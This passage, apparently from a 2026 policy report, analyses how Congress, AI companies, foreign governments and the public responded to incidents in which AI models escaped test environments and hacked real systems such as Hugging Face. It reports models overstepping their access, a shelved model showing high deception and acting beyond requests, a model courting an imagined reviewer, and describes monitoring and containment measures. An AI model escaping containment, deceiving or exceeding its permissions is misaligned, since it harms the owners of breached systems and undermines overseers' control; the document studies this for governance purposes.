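Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported on a last attempt in the Senate by John Kennedy, a Republican, who planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a normal vote, but a single objection blocks it. Kennedy thought anything more ambitious would be impossible before the election and probably afterwards. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed their talks had stalled.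 Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### The accord of 29 September

That same day, Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House and signed a voluntary agreement with them. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes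 the voluntary commitments as "morally binding".

The accord deserves more credit than its critics might give it. Its promise about unintended access addresses what went wrong in July more directly than most of the bills. The accord also came only ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while under the Stop Rogue AI Act, NIST would have needed a year just to write standards.

The accord is weak because companies face no consequences for breaking it. They can choose auditors who depend on them for future work, and there is no penalty for a poor result. Most of the voluntary AI programmes that Marchant surveyed had a similar weakness. The proposed board could partly address this if it had access to the companies' records and published what it found, but Trump named no members on the day of the signing.

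The president's behaviour also makes it less clear that he rejected the warning. On 14 September he dismissed the prospect of AI destroying humanity, but fifteen days later he signed a document about a different danger, AI hacking into other people's systems. Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention to the first danger, which is easier to ridicule, and may have distracted from the second, which had already happened. It may equally have provided the pressure that brought the executives to the White House. The order of events does not show which effect was stronger.

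### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Lieu had already suggested to Democratic leaders that a new House majority create a bipartisan select committee on AI. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to call company executives to testify, whereas Casar and colleagues could only request testimony in August.

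A Democratic majority can hold hearings without the president's consent but cannot easily legislate without it. To override a veto, supporters need two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, but the arithmetic is sound. A bill on incident reporting and audits might win the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, but a licensing regime almost certainly would not.

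All the bills of 2025 and 2026 expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In December, the one remaining way to pass them was to attach them to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes such a bill nearly every year, and members often add unrelated measures because it is likely to become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text of 8 December, has separate divisions for water projects and forest management. None of its nine divisions is devoted to AI, although the last, "Other Matters", can cover almost any subject. The sections on military research include a small pilot programme on data security for AI systems.

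In October, senators from both parties introduced a narrower proposal that would have fit well in a defence bill. It would tell the Pentagon to set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Since most frontier developers want government contracts, such a rule could reach them without a general AI law, though it would miss any developer willing to give up those contracts.

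### Problem, solution and politics

Many politicians in both parties accepted that there was a problem. Even before the breach, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) had warned that AI models could carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. There was less agreement on what the problem was, and under Kingdon's framework this was fairly clearly what was missing. The concerns raised each suggest a different law. Casar and colleagues put hacking and mass unemployment in the same letter, Coxon warned of extinction, and Gottheimer worried about unidentified agents on company networks.

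By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none that enough people had already accepted. Experts had settled most of the hard questions about radiation in the 1985 guidelines, before Chernobyl. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had also settled many of the hard questions about AI, but not the dispute over preempting state laws. Bullock considers the bill the best federal framework anyone has proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it preempts so much. Some in the industry objected to the audits instead. Removing preemption would have won over critics like Bullock and Cantwell but might have lost the Republicans who saw it as the main reason to support the bill.

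The largest obstacle to a federal law was political. Passing one requires the Speaker to allow a vote, 60 senators to agree and the president to sign, and in September 2026 the Speaker and the president were both opposed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But voters don't necessarily base their vote on what worries them, and the companies' opposition to particular provisions was better organised than the public's concern. AI executives and investors were also among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. That gives them access to him, though the donations alone don't prove that they changed his mind.

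If the Speaker and the president had been willing, Congress could probably have passed a narrow law, such as a duty to report incidents to CAISI. The dispute over preemption would still have made a comprehensive one difficult.

### Did the window close?

Pessimists can point out that attention peaked in the second week of September, and that within three weeks the Senate talks had stalled and the House had gone home. This fits Cairney and Zahariadis's account, in which most policy windows close before anyone uses them. The later incidents had no visible effect in Congress, even though Anthropic's October disclosure involved government websites. People may already have been getting used to such news, as Gwern predicted.

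Others can reply that five months is a short time. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which most accounts treat as a successful focusing event. Elections can also open a policy window, and this one replaced the leadership of both chambers. Trump has changed his position quickly at least once, signing an order in June that was nearly identical to the one he shelved in May. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it.

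This second reading seems more accurate for legislation in general, but it may not help people who think the deadline is near, because a law could still come too late. OpenAI's disclosure and the December defence bill are 140 days apart, which is long enough for AI's time horizon to double at the recent rate. If Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the breach, as it did after the oil spill, the horizon would have doubled about four times by then.

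Johnson and Tillis would answer that a law was never the right response because the system worked without one. Hugging Face contained the attack, OpenAI strengthened its tests, Anthropic cut off internet access, and the companies then signed common commitments while Congress was still arguing about jurisdiction. A statute written in August might have required precautions against one kind of escape just as developers were discovering others. This is a reasonable defence of the first few weeks, but the voluntary approach is harder to accept as a permanent arrangement because Anthropic was so slow to find some of its own cases. The accord promises outside auditors, who might have found these cases sooner. A fair test of the approach will be whether, by the middle of 2027, the companies have appointed auditors and let them publish unwelcome findings.

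### What one episode cannot show

The lack of a federal law after five months is only weak evidence that warning shots fail. Suppose an optimist thinks that 80% of such episodes lead to a law, and a pessimist thinks 10% do. Both expect any law to arrive at some point in the following two years, with no month more likely than another. The chance of seeing no law after five months is then:

optimist: 1 − 0.8 × 5/24 ≈ 83%

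pessimist: 1 − 0.1 × 5/24 ≈ 98%

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views should now give the pessimist about a 54% chance of being right, up from 50%. If there is still no law after two years, that chance rises to about 82%. The numbers are invented, but any similar ones would lead to the same conclusion, that most of the evidence from the 2026 incidents has yet to arrive.

No one can tell which event caused which response, because Mythos, the breach, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and a national election all came within seven months. The accord might have resulted from any of them, or from the companies' wish to avoid something stricter.

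The episode is also weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a much worse incident. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week would put the Speaker in a different position than a breach that one company contained. A different president might have signed a bill in September, so the outcome may partly reflect this administration rather than the effect of warning shots in general.

The governors of California, New York and Illinois had all signed frontier AI laws before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Congress had a series of real incidents to respond to and passed nothing in the next five months. In these cases, incidents have so far been neither necessary nor sufficient for legislation. Governors who were willing to sign and drafts that legislators could copy seem to have mattered more.

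## How AI companies, other governments and the public responded in 2026

AI companies reacted to the July breach much faster than Congress did. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders, and OpenAI paused some of its training. But the companies decided for themselves when to resume. Other governments responded mostly with declarations. China had the most detailed plans for AI emergencies, and it had begun making them well before the incidents.

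### The first weeks

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic began reading transcripts of its tests on 23 July, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. A week later it disclosed the first three break-ins.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company had relied largely on how the test environment was configured to keep its models contained. It added a program that monitors a model's actions, blocks any apparent attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed its cybersecurity tests and most of the training.

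Anthropic also wrote rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default. Testers should confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it. Testers should also instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. In the July cases, Claude had been told that it had no access, which may have made it doubt that the systems it found were real.

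OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach while it tightened isolation and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time.

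These pauses were short and partial. Even if every developer had stopped improving its models for about five weeks before that restart, AI's time horizon would have been only about a sixth lower than otherwise, at the recent rate of one doubling every 129 days. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some of their work but neither stopped.

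OpenAI and Anthropic also described similar decisions differently. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it too had paused some training after the incidents. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them financial reasons to choose their words carefully.

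### OpenAI crosses its own threshold

OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the "critical" tier of its safety policy until it could build better controls. On 1 September it announced that its forthcoming model Astra was the first to reach that tier, for its hacking ability. One of the policy's two tests is whether a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In one trial, Astra broke through a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

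In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The pledge may have had some effect, since the company had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it and decided that it was safe to continue. According to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026), the company had also rewritten its safety rules after the breach.

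Part of OpenAI's evidence came from a test modelled on the breach. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The previous version's good result had evidently been a poor guide to how this one would behave. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become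 more persistent in completing its tasks. Persistence is useful to customers, but it also makes a model more likely to work around a restriction.

Shelving a nearly finished product is better evidence of stricter standards than a promise is, but customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. One of those requirements is that a new model must now pass an alignment test before OpenAI uses it internally. This could matter more than any release date because the July breach happened inside the company, before any release.

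### What the breach caused

The breach clearly caused Anthropic to stop its tests in July. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, and it acted within two days. OpenAI's slowdown had more than one cause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cites the breach and, separately, early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. It attributes the two-week pause to the breach, but Astra's abilities might have delayed the model anyway.

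OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to attribute. The model might have failed the tests OpenAI used before July. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to look careful, because it announced the decision a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House.

Anthropic had been tightening its controls for months before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had started trying to please an imagined reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the company admits this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. The incidents therefore seem to have directed an existing effort towards this gap.

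Anthropic started quickly but took longer to close that gap. Its August rules on internet access covered cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company didn't announce a suspension of live web access for all internal evaluations until October. By then it had also found milder misbehaviour by Claude on real websites.

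| Response | Date made public | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops cybersecurity tests | 30 July (stopped 23 July) | 9 (acted after 2) | Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI pauses some training | By 30 July | 9 or fewer | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI reports on the breach | 26 August | 36 | Company report and METR investigation |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 69 | No release; test results from OpenAI |
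| Anthropic cuts web access for internal evaluations | 9 October | 80 | Anthropic's account |

Outsiders could check what had gone wrong better than they could check the remedies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to a separate investigation by METR. Anthropic first overlooked the January break-in and found it only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but it depends partly on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

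Outsiders have no comparable way to confirm that web access stays off or that staff answer alerts within half an hour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose website was involved, but a briefing does not let officials check these measures for themselves. On 29 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before moving past agreed levels of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the proposal left open who would verify this.

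### Responses to thousands of other incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger record to compare with the companies' responses in 2026. The study started with 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article representing each entry. It used a language model to extract what organisations and others reportedly did after the incidents, and classified 6,893 of the entries.

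An existing Massachusetts Institute of Technology list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of these reactions, so Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Across the three databases, the new categories account for 9,629 of 23,994 labels, or about 40%. In each database, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries fall under at least one new category.

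The study shows that AI incidents often lead to fines, lawsuits, withdrawals or denials, which plans written in advance tend to leave out. It does not show that any of these responses work. The data come from news reports, so a promise a company never kept counts the same as one it kept, and incidents that received no coverage are missing. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm because it delays the information that regulators and courts need. Anthropic's letter to Congress, which blamed a misconfiguration, is a mild example of how a company's first explanation can do this.

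### Speeches at the United Nations

Two months after the breach, AI was a leading subject at the UN General Assembly. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for limits on AI, gives an account of the week.

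On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who head OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Companies behind an accident rarely join the company that suffered it in asking for international rules.

The breach clearly influenced what people said that week, since the scientific panel referred to it directly. But the 22 countries included too few of those where companies build frontier models, and most of these companies are in the United States or China. A declaration of principle also does not bind the companies.

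### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue between them and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis is a precedent. The new channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack by the other, but only if the company responsible tells its own government promptly.

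Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

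An unwritten understanding can be useful, and leaders often agree on a principle before their officials draft a text. But it gives neither side anything to verify. It is also unclear whether the July breach prompted the understanding. A channel for AI incidents would be a natural response to the breach, but both governments had worried about military AI and each other's progress for years.

The earlier comparison of disasters suggested five conditions that make an international agreement more likely. In late 2026, these conditions favour an agreement to report incidents much more than one to limit AI development.

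| Condition | Duty to report AI incidents | Limit on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted institution | Partly: UN bodies, but nothing like the IAEA | No body able to inspect |
| Clear cause | Mostly: AI's role is not in doubt | Disputed: people disagree about what the incidents imply |
| Cross-border harm | Possible, slight so far | Possible, slight so far |
| Compatible interests | Probably, for a narrow duty | No |
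| Solution ready | Partly, in existing national and EU rules | Drafts without government support |

A reporting agreement could build on existing material, as the Chernobyl conventions did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) finds that Chinese, European and American rules are converging. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. China's guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Diplomats would still have to agree on whether to report near misses.

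### Chinese plans made before the incidents

China had started preparing for AI emergencies more than a year before the breach. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That September, the country's main cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the four stages China already uses for natural disasters.

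The committee also added preventing loss of control to its broader, non-binding safety framework. A separate voluntary framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, resembles the trigger-based rules described earlier. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

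Zhang and colleagues do not think this is enough. Chinese rules require assessments before public launch, but they mainly deal with content and ordinary security and do little about catastrophic risks during development. A rule that applies at launch would not have covered the July breach. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to protections at each threshold. Some Chinese companies have begun such work voluntarily. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results.

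Official language in China became stronger after the incidents. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

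The reference to models escaping constraints fits the summer's incidents, which may well have made such a warning easier to publish. But the planning agency's announcement also continues a policy that began in 2025. Neither the essay nor the promise to legislate is law yet, and the best evidence of a change would be a draft law that covers models before their launch.

### Britain and the European Union

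Britain's clearest change was to its own testing. The UK AI Security Institute used to give models internet access as standard in cybersecurity tests, including the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. According to Anthropic, it no longer does. The institute first described the incident publicly on 4 August and published a longer investigation in October. The change in testing is one of the few government responses in 2026 with an obvious cause, but it did not alter the law.

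The EU's AI rules also changed that summer, but lawmakers had decided on those changes before OpenAI disclosed the breach. In June, Parliament and the Council approved the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, and it entered into force six days after the disclosure. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August, on a date set in 2024.

In speeches at the UN, Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland called for stronger controls on AI. It would be a firmer sign of change if the European Commission used its new powers to investigate a developer whose model had broken out of a test environment.

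### Public opinion

There is little evidence on how the incidents affected public opinion. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll mentioned earlier, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Concern was therefore widespread after the incidents, but determining whether they increased it would require answers to the same question from a similar sample before July.

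Small changes would be hard to detect even then. If two polls each questioned 1,000 randomly chosen people and about 70% gave the same answer, the 95% margin of error on the change between them would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4 percentage points

A rise from 70% to 73% could therefore be chance. A larger rise would still have several possible causes, because Jacob Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter also received wide coverage. People who worry about AI companies also may not support a law. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may still oppose licensing because they distrust the government more or fear that China would overtake the United States.

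An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either an accurate account of the Hugging Face breach or an article on another subject, then ask both groups about specific measures, such as outside audits or a ban on superintelligence. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. A third group could read an account that stressed a configuration error, like the one in Anthropic's letter to Congress. If that group supported regulation much less than the people who read about the models' own behaviour, a company's first explanation of an incident could affect support for regulation as much as the incident does.
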